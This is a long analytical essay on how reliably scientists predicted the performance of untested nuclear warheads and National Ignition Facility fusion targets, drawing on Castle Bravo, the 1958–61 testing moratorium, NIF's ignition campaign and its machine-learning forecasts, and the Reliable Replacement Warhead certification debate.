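In the summer of 1945 Los Alamos had two kinds of atomic bomb. Its scientists doubted that the plutonium bomb would work, so they tested one in New Mexico on 16 July. They never tested a complete uranium bomb before the United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August, with a yield of about 15 kilotons. They had built both bombs with the same primitive computing equipment, so the difference in their confidence came mostly from the designs.

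The plutonium bomb depended on a very even implosion, a new and difficult technique. The uranium bomb worked on a much simpler principle, and physicists could measure in the laboratory most of what its success depended on. They also gave it a large margin. They skipped testing it both because they were confident in the design and because the country had barely enough enriched uranium for one bomb.

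Because of its simple design, the bomb was heavy, wasted most of its scarce uranium and might have exploded in a plane crash. A naval officer on board finished arming it in flight because he feared an accident on take-off. American designers soon concentrated on implosion bombs, which needed testing but made better use of their material.

South Africa also accepted a heavy, inefficient design. President F. W. de Klerk revealed in March 1993 that the country had built six simple uranium bombs and had since dismantled them. The government wanted the bombs mainly for political leverage, so these drawbacks mattered less than they would have to a superpower. Because South Africa never tested one, its case shows only that a government was willing to trust such a design. Hiroshima is the only case where an explosion showed that the trust was justified.

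The American military later had different priorities. When the requirements for a new warhead conflicted, the Pentagon put nuclear safety first, size and weight second, and reliability only fourth, according to Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*. The three Livermore scientists accepted that larger, heavier warheads would probably have needed less testing. But such warheads would have required different missiles at considerable expense, and the laboratory would still have wanted some tests.

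### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo, Los Alamos detonated a new kind of thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The device released 15 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), the most of any American test. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the expected yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6. In the same test series, a device called Romeo released about 11 megatons when its designers expected about 4, and Livermore's Koon released about 0.1 megatons when 1 was expected.

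In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, the Los Alamos scientists Bates and Chadwick (2024) report that reactions in one form of lithium in the fuel contributed little to the yield in simulations of Bravo with modern codes. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's codes. Bates and Chadwick thus showed that the usual explanation of Bravo is false. According to that explanation, the designers did not realise how much this lithium would add to the explosion. It seemed plausible because the estimated likelihood of the relevant reaction rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954.

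Bates and Chadwick suspect a different fault in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations of state, but few records survive and the real reason may never be fully understood. Experts had spent decades repeating the wrong lithium explanation for the most famous misprediction in their field, in internal Los Alamos documents as well as popular books. Without tests, a wrong diagnosis like this could stay in the codes unnoticed.

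*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that, eleven days before the explosion, Los Alamos told the scientists running the test that the yield could be 15 megatons, although the laboratory did not expect this. The scientists had asked for an upper limit as well as a best estimate. The organisers used the upper limit to protect people and the most likely yield to protect equipment. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had assumed an even higher limit when deciding how far away aircraft should stay, which may have saved lives.

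Bravo's designers thus stated their uncertainty better than they predicted the yield. Their range was useful for keeping aircraft at a safe distance, but it was too wide for certifying a weapon. Bravo's yield was also higher than predicted. If a primary's yield were too low by the same factor, it might not set off the secondary.

Scientists' extrapolation of Bravo's fallout also failed. Months before the test, they had estimated the fallout pattern by scaling up measurements from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada. Bravo turned out to be about 13,600 times larger, which multiplies distances by about 24 under the cube-root rule that analysts applied afterwards. Even with the true yield, the scaled pattern put the dangerous fallout far from the inhabited islands, but the actual fallout overexposed about 665 islanders.

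The planners rightly put little confidence in this scaling, since the Nevada explosion took place over dry desert soil and Bravo over wet coral. More importantly, most of Bravo's debris rose into the stratosphere, and the forecasters had not properly accounted for fallout from that height. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that the islands would have been contaminated even if the yield had been as expected, so a perfect prediction of the device's performance would not have prevented the harm.

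### North Korea and India

The first nuclear tests by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all worked. North Korea told China to expect about 4 kilotons from its first test, on 9 October 2006, but American intelligence put the yield at less than 1.

The warning to China makes a partial failure the most likely explanation for the small yield of North Korea's first test, but outsiders cannot be sure what North Korea was trying to achieve. It may have wanted only to demonstrate a nuclear capability, which Fetter lists among the reasons why states test, and a small explosion can do that. North Korea could learn from the result, and it conducted five more tests. The last, in September 2017, released more than 100 kilotons by most estimates. These tests show how much testing can help a state recover when a prediction goes wrong.

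India's case is harder to judge. On 11 May 1998 it exploded three devices at once, including one it described as thermonuclear. Government scientists said this device had released about 45 kilotons and that the total was nearly 60. Several foreign seismologists estimated the total at only 10 to 15. India's scientists replied that the simultaneous explosions and the local rock had made the foreign estimates too low, and they cited radioactive samples from the site. In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had helped organise the tests, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had fallen well short of its intended yield. The leaders of the weapons programme rejected this.

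India has not tested since May 1998 and the measurements from that time are secret, so the dispute remains open. Officials have said that the country could build weapons of up to 200 kilotons, but outsiders would have to trust an extrapolation from a result that even one of the organisers disputes.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1958 and resumed in 1961, after the Soviet Union did. Miller and colleagues report that seven new warhead designs entered the stockpile in between. By late 1961, inspections and the first new tests had shown that four of the 24 designs then in the stockpile had problems that only further tests could resolve. Half of the ten additional designs deployed by 1964 developed problems of this kind.

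The most serious case was the W47, the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. Designers wanted it to produce no nuclear yield if its explosives went off in an accident, but they had not achieved this when the testing moratorium began. Unable to test a safer design, they added a mechanical safety device. Similar devices had worked in other weapons, and the designers were fully confident in this one.

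Corrosion later stopped the mechanism from arming fully in many of the warheads that inspectors sampled. Many of the missiles' warheads would have been duds, and the number was growing as they aged. Engineers could not find a practical repair, so the laboratory replaced the primary with a safer one and confirmed the new design in a nuclear test.

The W47 is a weaker argument against simulation than it first appears. The fault was a corroded mechanical part, which inspectors found without a test, and not an error in a code's calculation of a nuclear explosion. The moratorium kept designers from trying the better solution and forced them to use a less suitable one. A modern laboratory could face a similar choice if it found a serious fault whose best remedy lay outside the tested range.

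The W45, a warhead for several short-range weapons, is a clearer case of a failed prediction. Livermore developed it partly during the moratorium, and its scientists had no reason to think that radioactive decay in one component would seriously affect the warhead. When they tested it in an aged condition, it gave half the expected yield. They could easily calculate how fast the component decayed, but not how the decay would affect the rest of the explosion. They needed five tests to establish the yields of the different versions and a new maintenance procedure.

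### The argument at Livermore

In March 1987 six members of Congress asked Livermore whether old warhead faults proved that the country had to keep testing. They wanted an answer from Ray Kidder, a physicist there who doubted that the faults proved this. The director agreed, and also asked George Miller, then in charge of the laboratory's defence systems, to write a separate report. Both reports appeared in October.

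Miller and colleagues found that 15 of the 41 designs added to the stockpile since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to find, assess or correct a problem. In three quarters of these cases, a test had revealed the problem. The authors stressed that experts had considered each design reliable and adequately tested when it entered service.

The list covers several kinds of trouble, and some designs appear more than once:

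| Problem | Designs affected |
|---|---|
| Performance after ageing | W84, W45, B43, B28/W49, W44, W50, B57, W59 |
| Risk of nuclear yield in an accident | W47, B43, W44, W50, B57, W59 and one unnamed design |
| Conventional explosive that deteriorated or needed replacing | W68, W45, W52, B61 |
| Performance in the cold | W80, B61 |
| Other | W47 (corrosion, vulnerability to missile defences), W79 (a part that was too hard to make) |

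Some new American designs worked as predicted but no longer met the safety standards, so it would be wrong to say that a third failed. The W79 artillery shell entered service with a known shortcoming, and the laboratory later confirmed a better version with a test. Miller and colleagues also acknowledged that designers had fixed most stockpile problems without a test, but they credited this to experience gained from testing.

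Kidder's report, *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, examined 14 designs that supporters of testing often cited. He blamed most of their faults on too little testing at the start, and concluded that the experience had "little if any relevance" to the stockpile of 1987. He thought the existing warheads deserved high confidence and that factories could rebuild them without proof tests.

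Kidder had already made part of this case in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, a reply to J. W. Rosengren's 1983 warning that a test ban would undermine the stockpile. He named the W45, W47 and W52 as weapons that had entered service without adequate testing. He argued that the laboratories should identify any warheads still in the stockpile that had the same weakness and correct it.

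Miller and colleagues answered that there was no such thing as a "thoroughly tested" weapon. The laboratories usually tested a design fewer than ten times and could not test every combination of age, temperature and handling. An advisory committee of the University of California, which then managed both design laboratories, agreed and also found that confidence in the stockpile "could not have been maintained undiminished without nuclear testing".

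Their best example was the W80, a cruise missile warhead. About twenty years after the moratorium, when it was ready for deployment, Los Alamos tested it at the lowest temperature it might meet in service. The primary gave only a small fraction of its expected yield, too little to set off the secondary. Designers had seen no sign of trouble in earlier nuclear tests, extensive computer modelling or hydrodynamic tests, including some in the cold. They changed the design, and a second cold test succeeded. In 1987 they still could not reproduce the failure in calculations from basic physics.

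The moratorium cannot explain this case, and the designers were experienced. Kidder could reasonably reply that the first cold test was part of testing the weapon thoroughly, and that it revealed the problem before deployment. But if testing had ended a year earlier, that test would not have taken place, and the laboratory would have judged the W80 reliable.

The W68, a warhead for the Poseidon submarine missile, shows how much the argument over testing depended on what "needed" meant. Its explosive was decomposing, so Livermore rebuilt the warheads with a more stable explosive that it had tried in an earlier nuclear test. It then tested the rebuilt version under extreme conditions, and the yield fell by more than the designers expected. They could not explain why, but considered the yield acceptable. Kidder had argued in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans* that no test was required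 to identify or correct the W68's problems. The result supports him on whether the repaired weapon would work. Miller and colleagues replied that the test had shown a gap in their knowledge, which led them to advise the Navy not to postpone certain maintenance.

Later events support Kidder's view on maintaining existing warheads. In 1987 Miller and colleagues thought weapon scientists' judgement might decay within three to five years without tests. By Miller's later account, confidence has lasted far longer.

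The two sides disagreed much less about new designs than their conclusions suggest. Miller and colleagues believed that even experienced designers could be wrong about a weapon they had tested several times. Kidder believed that old weapons were safe to rely on because designers had tested them thoroughly, and that insufficient testing explained the failures. An untested design is the extreme case of insufficient testing, so his explanation is also a reason to be wary of untested designs.

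### A base rate of surprise

More than a third of designs needed tests after deployment, while JASON informally estimated that only about 2 per cent of tests had confounded their planners. These figures differ partly because the first counts designs and the second counts tests. If every test had an independent 2 per cent chance of a surprise, a design tested six times would have an 11 per cent chance of at least one.

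Many tests also involved devices that differed little from earlier ones, so the rate of surprises for new designs, which is the relevant rate here, could be much higher than the rate for all tests. As an invented example, suppose that only 200 of the 1,054 tests were of substantially new designs and that all 24 of JASON's surprises were among them. The rate for new designs would then be 12 per cent.

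Miller and colleagues agreed that designers usually predicted the yield of a new device's first test correctly, because designers with test experience made or reviewed the predictions and most new devices used established technology with generous margins. Shortfalls tended to come later, when designers reduced the margins to fit the device to its missile, added safety features or tested it under extreme conditions. A good record in first tests is therefore encouraging for a conservative design that keeps its original margins, but less so for a finished weapon with the low weight and high yield that the military usually wanted.

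Five of the ten designs deployed between the resumption of testing after the moratorium and 1964 needed further tests, compared with three of the 11 designs in the 1987 stockpile that had entered it after 1970. The samples are so small that chance could easily explain the drop from 50 to 27 per cent. If each group is treated as a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 19 to 81 per cent for the early designs and from 6 to 61 per cent for the later ones.

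Some biases make surprises look too common. Historians retell Bravo, while few people outside the laboratories have heard of the many devices that performed as predicted. Miller's laboratory also had an interest in continued testing. Other biases make surprises look too rare. Miller's list covers only weapons that reached the stockpile, so it leaves out any design that failed and never entered service. Secrecy could hide failures as well as successes, and it kept one weapon on Miller's 1987 list unnamed.

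Early codes were crude, which is a good reason to discount Bravo and, to a lesser extent, the faults of the 1960s. It is a weaker reason to discount the W80 failure, because the W80's designers had much better computers and several decades of test results. Modern codes might have predicted that failure, but their developers already know about it, so reproducing it now would be weak evidence that the codes could have predicted it.

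On this evidence, a conservative design close to tested ones plausibly has a few per cent chance of surprising its makers. For a compact weapon with small margins, one in ten would not be a pessimistic guess. Neither figure applies to a design based on a new principle, for which the best guides are a handful of first attempts with very different results. The designers of Bravo and of North Korea's first device could both test their next attempt and correct it.

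## The National Ignition Facility as a check on predictions of something new

Many of the designers whose devices surprised them worked with crude codes, so a defender of simulation can reasonably argue that modern scientists would do better. The best public evidence on this comes from the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Livermore. Scientists there used advanced codes and some of the world's fastest computers to predict a result that no laboratory had achieved, then ran the experiment and published much of what happened. Reis and colleagues write that the problems NIF scientists work on closely parallel the physics behind a warhead's performance and safety.

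### How a laser ignites fuel

NIF's 192 laser beams enter a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser and heat its inner walls until they give off X-rays. The cylinder holds a round capsule, about 2 millimetres across, containing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The X-rays blow off the capsule's outer layer, and the recoil drives the rest inward. This squeezes and heats the fuel until some of the hydrogen fuses into helium and releases energy. If the helium nuclei heat the surrounding fuel enough for it to fuse too, the burn spreads by itself.

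Physicists call this spreading burn ignition, but they have used more than one test for it. The strictest requires a target gain above 1, where target gain is the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy delivered to the target. A gain of 1 is still far too low for a power station. NIF's lead designer, Kritcher (2023), wrote in *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* that the facility draws more than 300 to 400 megajoules for a shot, while the laser delivers about 2.

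Livermore has pursued ignition since the early 1960s, when John Nuckolls used a pencil and a one-dimensional simulation to predict that it would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy. The first success took two million joules, according to the laboratory's present director, Kim Budil, who described the prediction in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). S&TR's *The Future of Ignition* (2025), an article in Livermore's own magazine, recounts some of what scientists learned in between. Ray Kidder, who later disagreed with Miller about nuclear testing, led the first laser fusion project and developed early simulations for it. In 1977 the laboratory completed Shiva, a 10-kilojoule laser, and found that its infrared light produced fast electrons that heated the target too early and spoiled the implosion.

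### The campaign that ended in 2012

When JASON reviewed the plans for NIF in 2005, NNSA was aiming for ignition by 2010. The target date slipped to 2012, and NNSA then conceded that the laboratory had missed that date too, in a statement quoted by NIF's director, Moses (2012).

The National Ignition Campaign ended on 30 September 2012. Laser Focus World's *Photonic Frontiers* counts 37 attempts at ignition with frozen fuel. The best conditions were about a tenth of those needed. Nuclear News (2013) reports that the campaign's expert reviewers found too many uncertainties to say whether the approach would ever work. Callahan (2013) said in a talk that the pressure was too low by a factor of two to three, which meant the yield was too low by a factor of 5 to 10. On those figures, yield rises with roughly the square of the pressure, so a moderate error in predicted pressure causes a large error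 in predicted yield.

In Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition*, NNSA official Deeney admitted that he would have been announcing ignition if the fusion codes had been accurate. The whole schedule had assumed that the codes were reliable, and officials did not blame the laser for the failure. Deeney saw no reason to worry about the stockpile, because the laboratories could check the weapon codes against many past nuclear tests.

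That is a good defence of existing warheads but a much weaker one of new warheads, because Deeney's confidence came from tests of similar designs and not from the quality of the codes. The laboratories' predictions had just failed in a case where they had no such tests to rely on.

Scientists later worked out much of what had gone wrong. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, reproduce an analysis of a shot from March 2012. Its authors first simulated a perfectly symmetrical implosion and then added known flaws. The number of neutrons shows how much fuel fused:

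| Case | Neutrons (trillions) | Shortfall from the perfect case |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect implosion | 33,000 | None |
| Uneven X-rays only | 3,900 | 8 times |
| Support membrane only | 2,200 | 15 times |
| All flaws, two-dimensional simulation | 1,100 | 30 times |
| All flaws, three-dimensional simulation | 600 | 55 times |
| Measured in the experiment | 420 | 79 times |

The plastic membrane that holds the capsule in place is 110 nanometres thick, according to Reis and colleagues, several hundred times thinner than a human hair. Roughness on the capsule's surface would have cut the yield by a factor of five on its own. If the three effects multiplied, they would cut the yield by a factor of about 600, but the two-dimensional simulation that includes all three gives a factor of 30, so analysts could not have found the combined effect by studying each flaw separately.

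The three-dimensional result is only about 40 per cent above the measurement, a large improvement on the initial error of a factor of 79. But the analysis appeared in 2016, four years after the shot, and the researchers already knew the measured result. They also had X-ray images of imploding capsules that showed defects where the membrane touched the surface.

During the campaign, physicists had suspected something more exotic. The announcement of the *Workshop on the Science of Fusion Ignition on NIF* (2012) listed possible anomalies in equations of state, opacity and nuclear physics. Some of these questions are still open. Brunton reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* (February 2026) that NIF had a new instrument for checking the surprising opacity results from Sandia's Z machine. The membrane, however, was a part that the designers had put in the target themselves, and they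 had underestimated how much it mattered.

### From 170 kilojoules to 8.6 megajoules

Over the next nine years the team changed the target and the laser pulse many times. They altered the pulse to make the implosion more stable, replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones, put less gas in the cylinder and enlarged the capsule relative to the cylinder. By early 2021 the record yield was 170 kilojoules, according to Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion*.

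On 8 August 2021 a shot produced about 1.3 megajoules, nearly eight times the previous record, from 1.9 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of 0.7. The designers had made the capsule slightly smaller and narrowed the laser entrance holes from 3.64 to 3.1 millimetres so that more of the energy reached the capsule.

Later attempts to repeat the shot with the same design produced less energy. Kustowski and colleagues describe the design as extremely sensitive. Capsule defects and the laser's energy delivery vary slightly from shot to shot, so a design that works once can fall well short the next time.

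In September 2022 the laboratory raised the laser energy to 2.05 megajoules and used it to drive a thicker capsule, which simulations had suggested would tolerate flaws better. On 5 December this design released 3.15 megajoules, a gain of 1.5. It was the first fusion experiment to release more energy than its driver had delivered to the target. That capsule had visible impurities, and a cleaner one released 3.88 megajoules in July 2023.

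More laser energy did not reliably produce more fusion energy. Electro Optics' *NIF deliver high-energy yield with latest laser testing* reports a shot in which the laser delivered 2.2 megajoules and the fuel released 3.4, less than in July 2023. A shot in February 2024 released 5.2 megajoules.

A year later the team tried capsules in which the concentration of tungsten, added to block unwanted X-rays, rose and fell gradually through the shell instead of abruptly. The first notable result was 5 megajoules. Less than two months later, on 7 April 2025, the same design released 8.6 megajoules, over 70 per cent more, from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of 4.13. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better laser delivery.

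In February 2026, Brunton, who directs NIF, still listed 8.6 megajoules as the record. By then debris had damaged the final optics so much that the facility was limiting the laser to 1.9 megajoules. Managers did not plan to consider returning to 2.2 megajoules until the 2027 budget year.

### The forecast for December 2022

Shortly before the shot of 5 December 2022, a modelling group led by Brian Spears told Livermore's leaders how likely it was to ignite. The group published its method in *Science* in 2025, and news reports on that paper, including Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, give the probability as 74 per cent.

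Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives a lower figure for the forecast made in advance, 50.2 per cent, and calls it essentially a coin flip. Budil used a similar figure, "better than 50%", at a press conference the week after the shot, according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*. Kelli Humbird, one of the paper's co-authors, told Gizmodo that later changes to the model's physics had raised the figure from 50 to 70 per cent. The changes may well be improvements, but the group made them after it knew the shot had worked.

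To make the forecast, the group first studied what had gone wrong in the August 2021 shot and three of the repeats. They described the faults in each with eight numbers, such as how unevenly the X-rays pushed on the capsule and how much capsule material mixed into the fuel. These are hard to observe, so the group inferred them from what the instruments recorded, including the number of neutrons, the temperature of the fuel and the shape of its hot centre.

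The inference requires trying about a million combinations of the eight numbers to see which ones reproduce the measurements, and the physics code is much too slow for that. The group ran the code about 30,000 times and trained a neural network on the results, which approximates the code's results almost instantly. The group then used the network to find the likely faults in each shot, and combined them into one statistical description of how shots of that design vary.

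They then needed a version of the network for the new design. They expected as little as two weeks' notice before a shot, which was too short for another 30,000 simulations. So they ran a few dozen at carefully chosen settings and partly retrained the existing network on those, a method called transfer learning. Finally, they put the old faults into the retrained network and calculated how often the new design would release more energy than the laser delivered.

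The group had been developing the technique for years. In *Transfer learning to model inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2018), Humbird and Peterson applied it to Omega, a smaller laser, and found that networks retrained on real shots predicted results better than simulations alone. *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion* (2021) reports a similar improvement on seven shots used as a check.

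A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the forecast needs earlier shots of a similar design. Suppose a perfect shot of the old design would yield 4 units, but four real shots yielded 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, or 50, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the ideal. A perfect shot of the new design would yield 8. If the new design has the same faults to the same degree, it should yield 4.0, 2.4, 1.6 or 0.8 units. Two of these four results are above 2, so the forecaster puts the chance of exceeding 2 at 50 per cent. Now suppose the new design also has a fault that the old one never had, and it halves the yield. The results become 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, and none exceeds 2. The forecaster would still say 50 per cent, because the old shots contain no evidence of the new fault.

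The real method is better than this because it calculates how each fault affects the new design instead of assuming the same proportional loss, which is how the group could see that the thicker capsule would be more robust. But it still takes the faults from old shots. This was reasonable for December 2022, because the laser energy had risen by only 8 per cent and the capsule was a modified version of the previous one. With a completely different target, the group could still have run simulations but would have had no record of its faults.

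One success is weak evidence of whether a forecast of 50 per cent was right, because ignition would be only about one and a half times as likely if the true chance were 74 per cent. The predicted yield is more informative. The group expected two to three times the 2021 record, and the shot gave about 2.3 times. Kustowski and colleagues also report that later shots of the 2.05-megajoule design agreed with the predictions. Humbird had asked for this kind of check, saying after the first shot that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model".

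The group's figures for the August 2021 design agree less well than those for December. Livermore's article gives the August design a 17.3 per cent chance of ignition, while Kustowski and colleagues give it 7 per cent. The December estimates are 50 and 48 per cent. Small probabilities depend heavily on rare, favourable combinations at the edge of the distribution, where four shots provide hardly any data.

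Statisticians have ways to allow for errors that nobody has thought of. Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, tried two of them on several scientific problems. They typically doubled the central uncertainty and raised the estimated probability of extreme results by many orders of magnitude. Both methods compare independent lines of evidence to see how much they disagree. One of them cannot estimate the hidden error from a single line of evidence unless the user supplies an assumption about it. Designers of an untested warhead would be nearly in that position if their evidence about the whole device came only from codes that share data.

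Hatfield also describes how estimates of the laser energy NIF would need for ignition changed. An early prediction for the facility was about 1 megajoule, already a thousand times Nuckolls's figure from the 1960s. The estimates then rose repeatedly, reaching about 5 to 10 megajoules by 2022. A few months later, NIF achieved ignition with 2.05 megajoules, which showed that some estimates had become too pessimistic after years of disappointment.

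### Targets designed with AI

The 2022 forecast used AI to judge a design that people had proposed. Kustowski and colleagues later used the same approach to compare three more designs before anyone had fired them:

| Design | Predicted chance of ignition | Middle half of predicted yields (megajoules) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | 2.8 to 7.3 |
| B | 93% | 6.0 to 9.9 |
| C | 74% | 1.9 to 8.6 |

A designer who compared only the best plausible results would see little difference between B and C, but C is much more likely to perform poorly. The group suggested that a computer could search automatically for designs whose results vary little from shot to shot. It is unclear which of the three designs, if any, NIF later fired, so these predictions are not yet evidence for or against the method.

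AI systems have since started to propose targets too. A team from the three weapons laboratories has built the Multi-Agent Design Assistant, or MADA, around a specially trained language model. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes a demonstration in which a designer gave MADA a hand-drawn diagram of a capsule and a request in ordinary English. MADA wrote the input files for MARBL, a three-dimensional physics code, ran thousands of simulations of different capsule shapes and produced a new design.

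Livermore has not reported firing it, and there is no public result for any target that an AI system proposed. The lack of results is weak evidence against such designs, because NIF is slow to try anything new. Scientists submit proposals for a series of experiments 8 to 18 months ahead, and a change to the metal cylinder alone can take several months to design and make. The record shot of April 2025 had a more traditional origin. Physicists had wondered for years how to stop capsule material from mixing into the fuel, and simulations helped them and the target makers settle on the gradual tungsten layer.

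So far, MADA shows that an AI system can do much of the work of producing a simulated design. NIF's history is a reason to wait for the shot before concluding that such a design works, since the laboratory also had a simulated design in 2010 and it failed to ignite in the experiments that followed.

### How far the comparison with warheads goes

NIF's scientists predicted badly when they first entered the new range of conditions and much better after about a decade of shots in it. Kustowski and colleagues report about ten full-scale experiments with fusion fuel a year, which implies roughly a hundred between the failed campaign and the first ignition. Computers and codes also improved greatly, and nobody can say exactly how much of the progress came from them and how much from the experiments. But the experiments supplied evidence that faster computers could not have, including the pictures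 of the membrane's effect and the four shots on which the forecast of December 2022 was based.

The 2012 failure probably makes a conservatively designed new warhead look riskier than it would be. A NIF capsule operates at the edge of ignition. An 8 per cent increase in laser energy, together with a thicker capsule, raised the estimated chance of success from between 7 and 17 per cent to about 50 per cent. NIF's designers could add little margin because they could not make the laser much stronger, whereas a warhead's designers can add margin by accepting more weight. A warhead is also far larger than a 2-millimetre capsule, so a film 110 nanometres thick should matter much less. This argument is weaker for a compact weapon with small margins.

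In other ways NIF makes prediction look easier than it would be for a warhead. Scientists there can make a couple of dozen attempts at ignition a year, by Humbird's count, and observe them with more than 100 instruments. When a shot fails, they usually have some idea why, and can change one feature and try again. Designers can't learn this way from a warhead that nobody tests.

If the government had needed to rely on ignition in 2010 without firing the laser, it would have had the best codes available, fast computers, experienced physicists and outside reviews, much as it has for warheads. All of that supported a schedule that was wrong by more than a decade, and nobody would have found out without the shots. The comparison is somewhat unfair to today's laboratories, which know more about uncertainty than they did then, partly because of this failure.

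NIF will offer another test of such predictions in the 2030s. In April 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) approved an upgrade that will raise the laser's energy to 2.6 megajoules (*NNSA and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Advance Laser Upgrade*, 2026). Brunton expects the upgraded laser to start operating in 2032, if it is funded, and to allow yields above 30 megajoules, about three and a half times the present record from 25 per cent more laser energy. The scientists are extrapolating again, though this time from a design that has already ignited, and they have published the expected yield six years ahead.

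## Attempts to certify new warheads without a test

The weapons laboratories cannot explode a changed warhead to check it, the way NIF's scientists can fire a changed target, so they have to judge how far it can differ from the warheads that past tests covered. They have certified copies and modifications of old warheads, but no warhead with newly designed nuclear stages has entered the American stockpile since testing ended. The closest attempt was the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW), which the government cancelled in 2009 before it was certified. A new submarine warhead is now in development, and NNSA is studying several others.

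### Degrees of newness

Officials and their critics often argue about whether a warhead is "new", but the word covers very different cases. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, in *After the Reliable Replacement Warhead*, describes a continuum from exact copies of old weapons to designs that nobody has tested. For certification, the important difference is how much of the warhead a nuclear test has already covered:

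| Kind of warhead | What past nuclear tests covered | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt copy | The same design with its original parts | W88 with a new pit |
| Modified weapon | The design before the change | W76-2, W87-1 |
| New combination of tested parts | The parts, but not the combination | Shared warheads planned in the 2010s; probably the W93 |
| Variant of a tested design that never entered service | An earlier version | Livermore's RRW |
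| Design with no tested relative | Nothing similar | The first atomic bombs |

Certifying even a copy of an existing design can take years. NNSA certified the first W88 with a replacement pit in September 2007, after more than a decade of work, according to the agency's *Rebuilt W88 Warhead Formally Accepted For Use In U.S. Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (2007). The agency first had to restore the country's ability to make pits. Because the new pits came from a different manufacturing process, the laboratories also had to show that they would perform like the old ones.

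Designers in 1945 had no earlier tests to work from, yet they predicted the yield to within a factor of two. The National Academies call this remarkable and treat it as evidence that some new designs could do without a test, but no modern designer would accept an error that large.

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*, Congress started the programme in the 2005 budget with $9 million that the administration had not requested. Its stated purpose was to improve the "reliability, longevity, and certifiability of existing weapons and their components". NNSA responded by planning a series of new warheads, which Lewis considers well beyond what Congress had asked for.

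NNSA proposed building new warheads because the existing ones had narrow performance margins. Linton Brooks, who then headed the agency, said that designers had placed them "very close to performance cliffs" to meet the military's requirements. NNSA feared that small changes from refurbishment would add up until only a nuclear test could restore confidence in the warheads. It reasoned that a new warhead with larger margins would be easier to certify without a test. The Pentagon relaxed its requirement for yield relative to weight to allow these margins. NNSA also wanted the new warheads to be safer, easier to manufacture and unusable if stolen.

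Livermore and Los Alamos competed to design the first Reliable Replacement Warhead, known as WR1, which was to replace some of the W76 warheads on submarines from 2012. NNSA chose Livermore's proposal on 2 March 2007. In *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough*, the physicist David Hafemeister describes it as the more cautious of the two because its design had already undergone nuclear tests. Los Alamos's design was more creative but untested. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution*, Livermore's primary was derived from a well-tested device that had never become a weapon.

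The warhead that would have gone to sea differed from that device. Livermore's designers started from tested designs and raised the primary's yield to gain margin. They left out Fogbank, which had caused so much trouble in the W76, and planned new security features and cheaper manufacturing methods. They had good reasons for these changes, but each one made the old tests a less exact guide to the new warhead.

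Experts disagreed about whether the laboratories could certify such a design. In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences panel had doubted that stewardship would make it possible to certify new nuclear designs without a test. Hafemeister quotes the panel's two exceptions, which were to accept substantially less confidence or to return to simple designs like the Hiroshima bomb.

Five years later, a panel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) was more hopeful. Its report, *The United States Nuclear Weapons Program* (2007), concluded that the laboratories' work "could lead to a final design that is certifiable without a nuclear test". The panel's 13 members included three former laboratory directors, so it had plenty of expertise and some sympathy for the laboratories. But it had not examined the nuclear designs in detail, and it said that neither the design nor the certification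 method had yet been proven.

The panel also advised designers to put test pedigree and margin first and fit every other feature around them. It wanted hostile reviews by "red teams" that would go beyond the laboratories' usual checks on each other. It warned that without nuclear tests, people might fall for the delusion of "greater confidence as one gets further away from having tested that confidence".

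### JASON's review of 2007

The House Appropriations Committee asked JASON to examine the programme's "fundamental premise", that the country could design, build and field a new warhead without an underground test. Unlike the AAAS panel, JASON reviewed the design and wrote a classified report. Its unclassified summary, which Arms Control Today dates to 29 August 2007, said that "certification is not yet assured".

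According to JASON's findings, quoted in *JASON Questions RRW* (Lewis, 2007), the laboratories needed a way to measure how closely WR1 was connected to the old nuclear tests. They also needed more hydrodynamic and other non-nuclear experiments than they had planned, and a better understanding of how the warhead's materials would age and affect one another over several decades. JASON also wanted codes that could predict when a device would fail and where the codes themselves stopped being valid. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel says new nuclear warheads need more work* adds that JASON asked for an "improved physical understanding" of the system meant to make a stolen warhead useless.

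The request for codes that predict failure is the most demanding item on this list. Suppose a code predicts that a device works at its normal input of 100 and fails below 60. Ten successful experiments at 100 would be just as likely if the device failed below 95. An experiment at 70 could tell the two cases apart. The National Academies later suggested, similarly, that designers could build confidence in WR1 by planning an experiment that should behave abnormally and checking that it did. Without a nuclear test, designers can do this only for the implosion.

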